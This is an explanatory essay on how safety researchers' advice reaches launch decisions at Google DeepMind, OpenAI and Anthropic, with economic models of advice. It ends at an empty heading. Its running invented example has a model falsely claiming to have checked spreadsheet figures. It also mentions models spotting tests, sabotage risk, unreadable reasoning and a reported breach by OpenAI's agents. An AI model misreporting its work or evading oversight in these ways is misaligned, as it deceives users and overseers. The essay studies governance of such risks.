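# Influence without authority: how safety researchers shape capabilities projects inside AI labs

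## What separates advice from authority inside an AI lab?

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models learn from very large amounts of data and can then write text and code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The lab's main business is capabilities projects, which chiefly aim for a more capable model or product. Labs also employ safety researchers, including an alignment team that works on making AI systems do what their developers intend and on detecting when they do not. The literature defines "alignment" in several ways, not all of them compatible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) observes that much research in practice settles for "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists still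 know little about what goals or values, if any, a current system has.

Safety researchers usually have an advisory role, with the right to recommend but not to decide. Someone else, usually an executive, makes the launch decision, which is whether to release a model or use it inside the company. An adviser's influence depends a good deal on when she speaks up during a model's development and on what the company's rules require the listener to do next.

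### From an idea to a release

Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts. Because so much money is at stake, research leads and executives have to settle major questions before training starts, such as how big the model should be, what it should be good at and how many chips it may use. Safety researchers who take part in those discussions can affect all the work that follows, while those who don't first encounter the model after it has been built.

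Developers first collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, then clean and filter it. At this stage a safety researcher can argue for leaving out material such as laboratory protocols that would help someone make a biological weapon. In pretraining, the developers then expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but has not yet been adapted to a particular use. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that the choice of pretraining data greatly affects both what a model can do and what it tends to do. They also warn that experiments on the question are expensive, error-prone and slow to produce results. An adviser who wants different data therefore has to ask before the run begins, often without an experiment of her own to support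 the request.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. The reward may be based on human preferences or on a check that a program can run, such as whether a piece of code works. Safety researchers can influence this stage through the choice of what to reward. That choice matters more than it once did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains in capability increasingly to post-training and to extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and longer pretraining.

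Developers typically alternate post-training with tests, or evaluations, until the results meet their specifications. Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers, and others look for bad tendencies, such as misleading the user. A lab's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards and who approves a launch, may set when the tests take place. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, places trigger points throughout development and deployment, some for light checks and others for full evaluations. Safety researchers have their most obvious role in testing, because they can design the tests, run them and interpret the results. A clean result is weaker evidence than it looks, because performance in tests before release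 does not reliably predict behaviour in use, and models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

Before release, engineers combine the model with components such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests or answers. At the launch review, the responsible people compare the test results with the safety framework and approve the launch, delay it or attach conditions. A lab may face this decision more than once for the same model. METR's draft sets separate conditions for developing a model of a given capability, using it inside the company and releasing it. Internal use gets far less outside attention, and the public and policymakers know little about it.

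After release, the developers monitor the system and correct it through further fine-tuning or changes to the filters. Safety researchers can still achieve a lot at this stage if the lab runs the model on its own servers, but much less if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), because it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

### Who works there

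Capabilities teams design and train the models and build products on them. The alignment team is one of several groups that work on safety. Other staff work on misuse, which covers fraud, cyberattacks and help with weapons. Some companies also have a responsible AI team, which handles fairness, privacy and other present harms of their products. These groups may find different faults in the same model and want different remedies, so they rarely all give the same advice. The executives who allocate computing power and approve launches have authority over all of these teams.

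*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) takes a scheme that other industries use to divide up risk management and adapts it to AI companies. The people who do the research and build the products form the first line, and they must also manage the risks they create. The executives in charge of product development are ultimately responsible, and Schuett advises against splitting that responsibility among several of them because that can dilute it. Similarly, in companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), senior managers such as the head of research or the head of product own the gravest risks. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work and may not also run research or product development. A committee of the board, or an independent body, oversees the whole arrangement.

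Under this design, the person who receives the adviser's warning is often the person responsible for releasing the product. There are decent reasons for this. The head of product knows the system, can order changes to it and cannot blame a safety department for a bad outcome. But the head of product is also working to a deadline when the warning arrives.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes the task of internal auditors as giving the board assurance that the company's risk management works. Auditors could tell directors if executives ignored test results, and whistleblowers could turn to them. Their task does not include approving or refusing launches, and Schuett warns that senior management can capture them.

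An alignment team does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Its members may develop a training method that goes into the product and then advise on whether the product is safe, which makes them critics of something they helped build and have a stake in.

### A ladder from informing to vetoing

Several positions lie between having no say and having the last word, and an invented case shows how they differ. Ten days before a launch, a tester runs 200 trial conversations in which a new model does office work for a user. In 14 of them, the model reports checking the figures in a spreadsheet, but the logs show that it didn't. The head of product decides whether to launch.

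The finding is open to dispute. The European code defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and 14 cases in 200 might qualify. Casper and colleagues distinguish dishonesty, where a system asserts something that contradicts what it internally represents as true, from incompetence, where it never forms an accurate representation. The head of product may call the problem a bug, while the tester may suspect something worse but have no way to settle the question in ten days.

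If the safety researcher has only the right to *inform*, she can send the project lead the logs and explain what they mean. He doesn't have to read them or reply, and he can still launch on schedule. The management consultancy Bain & Company calls roughly this role "input" in its scheme for assigning decisions. People in that role supply facts and may offer their judgement of a proposal, but they can't veto it.

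A right to *recommend* lets the tester propose a course of action as well as report the facts. She proposes a two-week delay, a new round of post-training that penalises false claims of finished work, and a repeat of the test. The head of product then has a proposal to answer, and a refusal is easier to notice afterwards. He can still refuse, or he can accept the easier half of the proposal and launch on time with a notice telling users to check the figures themselves. Much depends on who writes the document he reads. If a product manager drafts the recommendation and the tester only contributes to it, her 14 cases may end up as a line under "known issues".

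*Escalation* means passing a concern up the management line until someone with the power to act decides. If the tester has a recognised right to escalate, she can take her case to the chief executive without the head of product's permission. At NASA, a "formal dissent" is a substantive disagreement with a decision, important enough to warrant a timely review by higher management, and it can rise level by level to the agency's Administrator (NASA, 2023). Staff called technical authorities, who cover engineering, safety and health, guide the dissent. In the invented lab, the head of product can no longer control who hears the objection, but he can still argue his side, and the chief executive may well back him. Unless the rules suspend the launch during the review, he may also launch before the review ends.

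On all of these rungs, the launch goes ahead if everybody above the tester does nothing. With a right to *block unless overruled*, her objection stops the launch until a named superior, such as the chief executive, sets it aside. The chief executive can do that within the hour, and the tester then has no further recourse. But somebody senior has to look at the 14 cases and sign the decision to ignore them. That is a real burden for a busy executive, and if the model later misleads a customer about a payroll, there will be a record of who knew about the problem.

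A *veto* is the right to stop a decision that others want to take. If the tester holds one over public release, no manager can launch while she refuses. The head of product can try to persuade her, or fix the fault and ask for a new test. The strength of her veto depends on its scope and on how secure her position is, because he can also call the release a "research preview" and claim that her veto does not cover previews, or press for a more accommodating tester next time.

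Real rules do not always fit a single level of authority. *Who Has the D?*, a 2006 Harvard Business Review article, separates those who must agree to a recommendation before it proceeds from the person who finally decides. Whether such a requirement amounts to a veto depends on what happens when they do not agree. METR's draft for an imaginary developer includes a strict requirement of this kind. Before internally using a model that can more than double the speed of machine-learning researchers, the developer must write a safety case, a structured argument that the model will not sabotage the company or set off an unsafe acceleration in capabilities. Under the draft, a governance board and an outside organisation should both approve that case.

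The same person can have different levels of authority over different decisions. A head of alignment may have full control over her own team's experiments, a right to make recommendations about post-training, and no recognised role in deciding how large the next model will be.

The ladder describes formal authority. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A subordinate has real authority without formal authority when a superior who knows little about a matter approves whatever the better-informed subordinate proposes.

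### What is already settled by launch day

Launch decisions attract most of the attention because each has a date and an owner. But by the time the tester finds her 14 cases, other people have already made the choices that produced them. Perhaps the post-training team rewarded answers that users rated highly, and users gave high ratings to confident reports of finished work. Casper and colleagues note that training a chatbot to say what users approve of can teach it to pander to their opinions. A researcher who had questioned the reward three months earlier might have prevented the fault with an afternoon's argument. Ten days before launch, fixing it requires a delay and a lot of computing time, even if the researcher can veto the launch.

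Other training choices are harder still to reverse. To reduce the risk that a highly capable model sabotages its developer's work, METR recommends avoiding reinforcement-learning environments that reward sabotage-like behaviour. It also recommends keeping the model's written reasoning open to inspection, which means not training that reasoning directly to look well behaved and being wary of designs in which the model reasons in a form people cannot read. A launch committee can ask whether the developers did these things. If they did not, it can hold the model back or add safeguards, but neither step undoes the effects of the training.

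Safety researchers' influence also depends on their resources. The European code requires companies to provide resources to the people it makes responsible for risk, including staff, money, access to information and computing power. With enough computing power, the tester could run 20,000 conversations instead of 200, or retrain a small version of the model to show that her proposed fix works. Without it, she can bring the head of product only a problem and a guess about how to fix it. An executive who never overrules a safety recommendation can still weaken the next one by giving the chips to another project, and nobody would record that as a rejection of advice.

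Decisions about research direction take longer to have an effect. A tester's ability to tell a dishonest model from a mistaken one depends on whether someone, perhaps years earlier, funded interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. It also depends on whom the lab hired and which projects it let lapse. Few of these decisions go through a launch review.

Safety researchers have less evidence when they advise early. Before training, they can offer only a forecast, and a capabilities researcher may reasonably answer with a different one. By launch they have logs, so a lab that gives them a strong voice only at that stage hears them when their evidence is best but the changes they ask for are hardest to make.

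## How does a safety recommendation reach the people who decide?

The tester who caught a model claiming to have run spreadsheet checks that it hadn't must get her 14 logs to somebody who can delay the launch. Her route would differ between Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three have published safety frameworks, but these cover severe or catastrophic harm, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or a model that undermines human control. A false claim about a payroll probably isn't that serious, unless she can show that the same tendency would let the model deceive the people overseeing it. Somebody therefore has to decide which procedure applies before anyone weighs her advice.

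### Google DeepMind: up the management line

Rohin Shah leads work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) at Google DeepMind, the Google lab that builds the Gemini models. For an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025 and published in 2026, listeners asked whether his team had a hard veto over training or deploying a model. Shah answered that "our role is advisory", and that if Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, disagrees with a recommendation, Pichai's decision is the one that matters. Shah, who was speaking for himself and not for the company, also thought a veto was the wrong thing to want.

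If Shah believes that something is wrong, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan. If she agrees, she takes it one level up and recommends that the company not launch the model. In his account, the recommendation depends on her agreement, and he did not describe what happens when she disagrees.

Dragan started as head of safety and now co-leads Gemini's post-training. A complaint about what post-training rewarded therefore reaches someone who can change the rewards, perhaps without a launch decision. That person is also responsible for the work being criticised, as in Schuett's first line of defence.

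Some findings need no such sponsor. Before any launch, the company tests the model for what Shah called present-day safety, such as whether it will help to write a suicide note or incite violence, and will not launch it if the results are bad enough. The tester's 14 cases would have their best chance by this route, provided that one of the standard tests covered false reports of finished work. Her time would still be limited. Shah said that the company keeps launch schedules as short as it can, which pushes evaluators towards tests that run quickly. They can ask for more time, though "not an infinite amount".

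Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, in force since April, sets out a more formal process for the most severe risks. It centres on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, evaluators test how close it comes to each level. If a result crosses an alert threshold, set some way below the level, staff analyse the risk and draw up a response. They then build safeguards and assess the risk that remains. A model that has reached a critical level also needs a safety case.

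External release must then wait until "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. High-risk uses inside the company need the same approval when the risk comes from misalignment or from models that speed up AI research itself. On paper this is much stronger than an advisory role, because a launch cannot go ahead without explicit approval. But the power to approve belongs to the governance function, which the framework does not identify, rather than to the researchers who write the assessment. The framework's one-paragraph governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures". A newsletter commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and notes how far the framework relies on internal judgement.

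Shah has defended the company's reticence, though he was speaking about the first version of its framework, which critics called weak because it never used the word "commit". He thought it gave the public a more accurate idea of what Google would do, and said he trusts Google's wording more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's because Google is so wary of promising anything. That is a fair reason to avoid promises, but a less persuasive reason to withhold the name of a committee.

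Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, names Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body "which approves model releases". Products built on the models go through separate reviews. The forum is probably the governance function mentioned in the framework, though Google does not equate the two. Google describes the forum without listing its members or explaining how they settle disagreements, so it is hard to tell whether a recommendation from Dragan goes to the forum, to Pichai or to both.

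The same report describes an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The council advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. A researcher worried about where the company will be in three years might want to raise that concern with the council, but it has no stated role in approving releases.

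### OpenAI: a committee between researchers and executives

OpenAI routes safety recommendations through a standing committee. The beta version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, created a Safety Advisory Group to bring together expertise from across the company for its leadership and board. A separate Preparedness team was to run evaluations, forecast risks and send the group regular reports, which would include safeguards proposed by other safety and security teams.

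The Safety Advisory Group kept its central place in the second version of the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI adopted in 2025. The document describes it as an internal, cross-functional group of company leaders who oversee the framework and recommend the level and type of safeguards. The framework has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to such harm and also needs safeguards during development. The group judges whether the safeguards are good enough. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it may recommend approving the deployment, or ask for further evaluation or stronger protections.

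A researcher's finding loses detail at each step on its way to the executives. She begins with logs, somebody turns them into a report, and the group uses the report to judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a severe risk. Her preferred remedy may be left out at that last step. But the advice reaches the executives with the support of several senior colleagues, which gives it more weight than she could alone.

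What the framework calls "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject that advice, so the group can only recommend, even though its members are leaders themselves. When the company's head of preparedness moved to other work, a spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had consolidated all safety governance under the group (*Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*). Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years, chaired it at the time. Its leadership rotates in one-year terms, so the chair may have changed since. The spokesperson said rotation brings in new perspectives, but it also gives each chair about a year to build the standing that an adviser without a veto needs.

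The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the executives' decisions and can delay a model launch over safety concerns, according to Peters's 2024 Verge report, *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. A recommendation that the executives reject could therefore still prevail if the committee learned of it and chose to act.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, on terms that also affect how its directors weigh such advice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that has followed those terms, counts 20 concessions by the company. In the group's view, the most important is that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. For example, a director may not count stockholders'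 losses as a reason to refuse a two-month delay, even if it would cost the company a great deal of revenue.

OpenAI's rules have been changing since the summer of 2026. In July its own AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. The Financial Times had meanwhile reported that the company disbanded the Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The disagreement matters because the beta framework made that team responsible for supplying the Safety Advisory Group with evidence, and without it the group could still exist but have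 much less information to work from.

No replacement text seems to have appeared by late November. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still applied the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold to the company's newest model and linked to the 2025 announcement. A May document explaining how OpenAI's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026) also kept the framework as the foundation.

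OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a new process in which a model passes through three stages. Researchers first train and test it in isolated environments, then employees use it for practical work, and finally outsiders get access. The model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Safety researchers therefore get a formal chance to object before the company's own staff start relying on the model, when a public launch may still be some way off.

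The post is less definite about who settles the objection. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. Taken literally, this makes the group's review optional, which would be a weaker requirement than the one in the 2025 text. But it may equally be a loose summary of a stricter internal rule. Until OpenAI publishes the rewritten framework, the 2025 version remains the better guide to who advises and who decides, though the November post is more reliable on when those steps happen.

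In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed published an open letter to board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. They asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety. OpenAI replied that it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

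### Anthropic: a safety officer who shares the decision

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a designated safety official a share in the decision. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since 8 July, the main document is a Risk Report, which covers the company's publicly released models and some that it uses only internally. In it, Anthropic sets out the remaining dangers, explains whether the benefits justify them and says how it decided to proceed.

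Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then comment on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and the internal feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. Together they make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. They then send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the management line.

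If the tester thinks the draft plays down her 14 cases, she can say so in a comment, which goes with the report to the two people who decide and then to the two bodies that oversee them. At Google DeepMind, by Shah's account, her objection would need a manager who agreed with it.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves relevant development and deployment decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources and interprets the policy where its meaning is unclear. The approval power matters for individual launches because Risk Reports appear every three to six months, not with each new model. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, but smaller releases may fall between reports. Since the officer and the chief executive decide jointly,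 the officer's refusal should amount to a veto. However, the approval procedure has no rule for breaking a tie, and an officer who refuses is an employee opposing the head of the company.

Anthropic's board and trust usually learn of the decision after it has been made. But they must both approve the Risk Report if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because rival models already pose it. Anthropic introduced this rule in February 2026, in the same rewrite that dropped its earlier pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Google DeepMind's assessors may also consider what rival models can do and how well their makers protect them, but this is one consideration among several and does not send the decision to a higher body. If an adviser's objection were answered with "our competitors have already released this", it would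 get a second hearing at Anthropic, which Google's framework does not promise.

The trust has gained other powers over the year. A change in April let it request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of policy revisions. It can also appoint a majority of the company's directors, as CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported in October. That power is considerable, but using it is a slow way to contest a launch that is days away. The trust's members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the national security expert Richard Fontaine.

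Staff who believe the company has broken the policy can report it through a separate channel, anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among recipients who include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, the recipients must include a board member. Anthropic has committed to investigate promptly, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter on all such reports, including those it could not substantiate. If it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and may also tell the public. A policy revision posted in March added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

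This channel is for reporting breaches, not bad judgement. If the chief executive and the officer read about the 14 cases, discuss them for an hour and approve the launch, they have followed the procedure. The tester may think the decision is badly wrong, but she has no breach to report. She could still speak publicly, within limits. Anthropic says it will not use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

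### The three routes compared

| Lab | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | What the lab publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Shah's team, through Anca Dragan | The Launch Review forum approves model releases; Pichai's decision prevails over the team's advice | Presumably Pichai; the framework names no body for appeals | Safety framework, model cards, reports on tests against the critical levels |
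| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI Leadership | The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a launch | Safety framework, system cards, announcements of thresholds reached |
| Anthropic | Internal experts who draft the Risk Report, and colleagues who comment on it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and trust too, if the case rests heavily on marginal risk | The policy sets out no routine reversal; the trust can appoint a majority of the board | Risk Reports with redactions, safety roadmap, log of policy changes |

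The routes in the table are less settled than they look. The Google DeepMind entry combines one researcher's description with two company documents that use different names for what may be the same body. Anthropic has issued five versions of its policy since February 2026. In all three cases, an ordinary researcher is at least one step away from the people listed in the third column.

### What outsiders cannot check

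No lab publishes a running tally of the safety recommendations its executives receive and how they respond. Outsiders cannot find out how often Dragan relayed a recommendation not to launch, how often OpenAI's executives rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice, or whether Anthropic's officer has ever refused to sign. Companies sometimes announce that they have delayed or withheld a model, but they have less reason to announce that they launched one against safety advice.

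Even a full count of recommendations would be hard to interpret. If a lab accepted 38 of 40 in a year, its executives might take safety advice very seriously, or its researchers might have learned to ask only for what they will get. The count would also leave out concerns that a manager talked someone out of. And it would miss the most effective kind of influence, when an engineer fixes a fault after a conversation in the canteen, because that leaves almost no written record.

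Anthropic discloses the most about its reasoning. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), observes that the company's Risk Reports go further than the usual documentation for a model because the company has to explain why it went ahead. The policy requires Anthropic to publish the report but not the internal feedback, so readers see the argument that prevailed. At least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions and can notice if the public version leaves out something important.

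Most of what the public knows about lapses comes from the companies themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The current policy provides for a roughly annual review by a third party, but only of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, so a reviewer could confirm that the right two people signed a Risk Report without assessing whether they should have signed it.

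Outside reviewers of the Risk Reports themselves have a broader task. They see a version with few or no redactions, and they may publish their disagreements with Anthropic's reasoning. The policy requires this review in only two cases. The first is when the trust asks for it. The second is when a report covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board, and under the normal procedure the chief executive and the officer have already approved it by then. The company says it wants to move the outside review ahead of the board's.

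Shah, too, would like outside auditors to have enough access to examine a company's practices and publish their findings, probably with some redactions. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with third-party safety assessors. Google obtained independent assessments of its Gemini 3 model from Apollo Research and other firms, and gave the UK AI Security Institute early access. Such testers can discover that a model misreports its own work, but they would also need the company's emails and meeting minutes to find out whether an employee had already warned the head of product.

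## Why would an executive follow advice that does not bind?

Executives at Google DeepMind and OpenAI are free to reject a safety recommendation, but they may have reasons to accept it. Economists have long studied bosses who have the right to decide but depend on subordinates who know more and want something slightly different. Two of their models help explain a safety team's position. Aghion and Tirole ask when a boss will approve whatever a subordinate proposes. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) ask how much of an adviser's message a boss can believe.

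### When the boss knows less than the adviser

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a "principal", such as a chief executive, hires an "agent", such as a division manager, to find a worthwhile project. There are at least three candidates, which all look alike at first. Each would affect the principal's profit and the agent's private benefits, such as an easier job or better career prospects. Some would turn out so badly that neither person would pick a project at random. If they do nothing, both get zero.

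The principal and the agent then both investigate the projects. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent has probability e of learning the same, and otherwise also learns nothing. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort than the last. The agent then makes a recommendation and the principal decides.

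A principal who has learned the facts chooses the option he prefers, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent knows the facts, the principal approves the agent's proposal, and if neither knows them, nothing happens. If the principal learns the facts with probability E and the agent independently learns them with probability e, the agent's proposal determines the outcome with probability (1 − E)e, which measures the agent's real authority. Suppose that e is 0.8. When E is 0.9, the agent's real authority is only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. When E falls to 0.3, it rises to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, even though the principal has the same right to decide.

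To see why the principal goes along with this, let B be the profit from his favourite project and b the agent's benefit from hers. Their expected payoffs are:

- Principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − the principal's cost of learning
- Agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − the agent's cost of learning

α and β measure congruence, or how far the interests of the principal and the agent agree. If the principal approves the agent's favourite project, he can expect a fraction α of the profit his own favourite would bring. If he imposes his favourite, the agent can expect a fraction β of the benefit she would get from hers. Both fractions are above zero and at most one. In the simplest version, where only two projects are worth considering, α and β both equal the chance that the principal and the agent prefer the same one.

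The principal gains (1 − E)eαB by listening. With E at 0.3, e at 0.8 and α at 0.5, this gain is 0.28B, on top of the 0.3B he can expect from his own knowledge. He would approve the agent's proposals even if α were only 0.1, because the alternative is to do nothing and earn nothing.

Low congruence also reduces the agent's influence less directly, by giving the principal more reason to investigate for himself. The principal's marginal gain from learning more is (1 − αe)B. If e is 0.8, the gain is 0.28B when α is 0.9 and 0.84B when α is 0.2, so a principal who expects little from the agent's favourite projects has three times as much to gain from learning more. He therefore investigates more, which raises E and reduces the agent's real authority.

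The agent then has less reason to investigate, because her marginal gain from learning is (1 − E)b. Suppose, for simplicity, that her best choice of e is 1 − E. Her real authority is then 0.49 when E is 0.3 and only 0.01 when E is 0.9. Close supervision therefore reduces an adviser's real authority more than the earlier figures suggest, because those figures held her effort fixed.

Aghion and Tirole find that a firm does best to give a boss more subordinates than he can comfortably supervise, because subordinates look harder for good projects when they know he has little time to interfere. Urgency has a similar effect, because the boss spends less time checking a proposal before approving it when the product will soon be obsolete.

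### Why a known bias blurs the message

Crawford and Sobel concentrate on whether the decider can believe the adviser. In the standard example of their model, the adviser sees a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the decider does not. He hears her message and chooses a number as his action. He wants the action to match the true number, while she wants it to be higher by b. Here b is the adviser's bias, not the private benefit in the previous model. Each of them loses the square of the distance between the action and the one they wanted. Economists call this "cheap talk" because the message does not directly affect either person's loss and the decider cannot check it.

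Suppose the adviser wants a decision 0.1 higher than the decider would choose (b = 0.1), and the decider believes every number he hears. If she sees 0.5, she will report 0.6 and get what she wants. If he learns to subtract 0.1, she will add 0.2. Exact reports therefore can't stay credible, though a vaguer one can.

*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives the solution for this bias. The adviser says "low" if the number is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The decider responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who sees exactly 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both. She prefers 0.15 if the number is lower and 0.65 if it is higher, so she has no reason to lie, even though she is biased and the decider knows it.

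With more than two messages, each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. Wolitzky (2024) derives this from the same kind of indifference at each boundary in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory. For N messages, the extra lengths add up to 2N(N − 1)b. This total must be less than 1, because the scale has length 1 and the first range needs some room. The largest N that meets this condition is the maximum number of distinct messages. With a bias of 0.01, the total is 0.84 for seven messages and 1.12 for eight, so the limit is seven.

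| Adviser's bias b | Distinct messages | Narrowest range | Widest range | Decider's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.25, the adviser sends the same message whatever she sees, so her advice carries no information and the decider's error is the same as if he had never asked. But moderately biased advice is still useful. At a bias of 0.05, three crude messages remove about four fifths of his error.

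The adviser's lack of credibility hurts her too. Her expected loss is always the decider's plus b², so both would be better off if she could tell him more. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, points out that even two people with identical interests can end up in a "babbling equilibrium", in which the adviser's messages bear no relation to what she knows and the decider ignores them. If he never reads her reports, she gains nothing by writing careful ones, so she may write careless ones, which he is right not to read.

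People seem to be somewhat more honest than the theory implies. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports laboratory experiments in which less information got through when the two sides' preferences diverged, as Crawford and Sobel would expect. However, senders consistently revealed more of the truth than purely strategic senders would. The experiments therefore give some support for the effect of bias on advice, though the exact number of messages is best taken as an illustration.

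### What the models imply for a safety team

Aghion and Tirole wrote about boards, managers and thesis supervisors, and Crawford and Sobel wrote about an adviser in the abstract. Applying their models to an AI lab extends their work, and nobody has measured E, α or b for a real launch decision.

If the first model is right, a safety team has the most influence where it is expert and the executive is overloaded. A head of product with a dozen decisions to make that week has little time to read test logs, while the tester who found the 14 false reports has read all of them. Her influence will also vary by subject. A head of research who has trained many models may know nearly as much as she does about which answers to reward, but much less about whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. The tester would then have little real authority over training, where a timely objection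 could achieve the most, and more over how safety tests are interpreted.

In the second model, the hidden number is the seriousness of the fault and the action is the length of the delay. The tester wants a slightly longer delay than the head of product does, perhaps because she gives more weight to harm to users. If her bias is 0.05, she can credibly call the fault minor, moderate or serious, but "minor" covers only the lowest 13% of the scale, while "serious" covers the top 53%. He can take her almost at face value when she calls a fault minor, but when she calls it serious, he can't tell whether it is middling or disastrous. An adviser known for caution may therefore be most informative when she says that an AI model is fine.

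The head of product may not know how biased the tester is. Morgan and Stocken, as described by Blume and colleagues, studied a decider who is unsure of the adviser's bias. They found that an adviser who fully shared the decider's interests could report low values exactly, but not high ones. In an AI lab, even an unbiased tester would struggle to convey exactly how bad a serious fault was, because a more cautious colleague would have used the same words.

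A reputation for always objecting makes a safety researcher's advice easy to ignore. Sobel shows that cheap talk conveys nothing when the adviser wants to push the decision in the same direction whatever the facts, because she would always send the message that pushed it furthest. Suppose that 10 launches in every 100 have a serious fault. If a tester objects to 8 of those 10 and to 9 of the 90 sound launches, the chance of a serious fault when she objects is 8 in 17, or 47%. If she objects to all 100, the chance stays at 10%, so an executive who ignores her objection loses no information.

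An adviser in this position may still be believed when she compares things. Sobel describes a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which an adviser who cannot credibly say how large two quantities are can credibly say which is larger. The head of product may dismiss the tester's claim that two faults both deserve a delay, yet believe her about which to fix first. But Wolitzky doubts how robust such results are when the adviser always wants the same thing. If the tester has a private interest in one of the faults, perhaps because her own team studies it, that interest may determine her ranking.

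Bias is not simply a defect for a lab to remove. The tester may want a longer delay because she counts harm to outsiders that the company will never pay for. Aghion and Tirole note that a principal can increase congruence through hiring, training and career design. They also show that pay tied to profit increases the agent's real authority, partly because the principal sees less need to check her proposals. A lab that did all this to its safety team would probably follow the team's advice more often, but it would also hear fewer objections on behalf of people outside the company.

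### If the launch goes ahead by default

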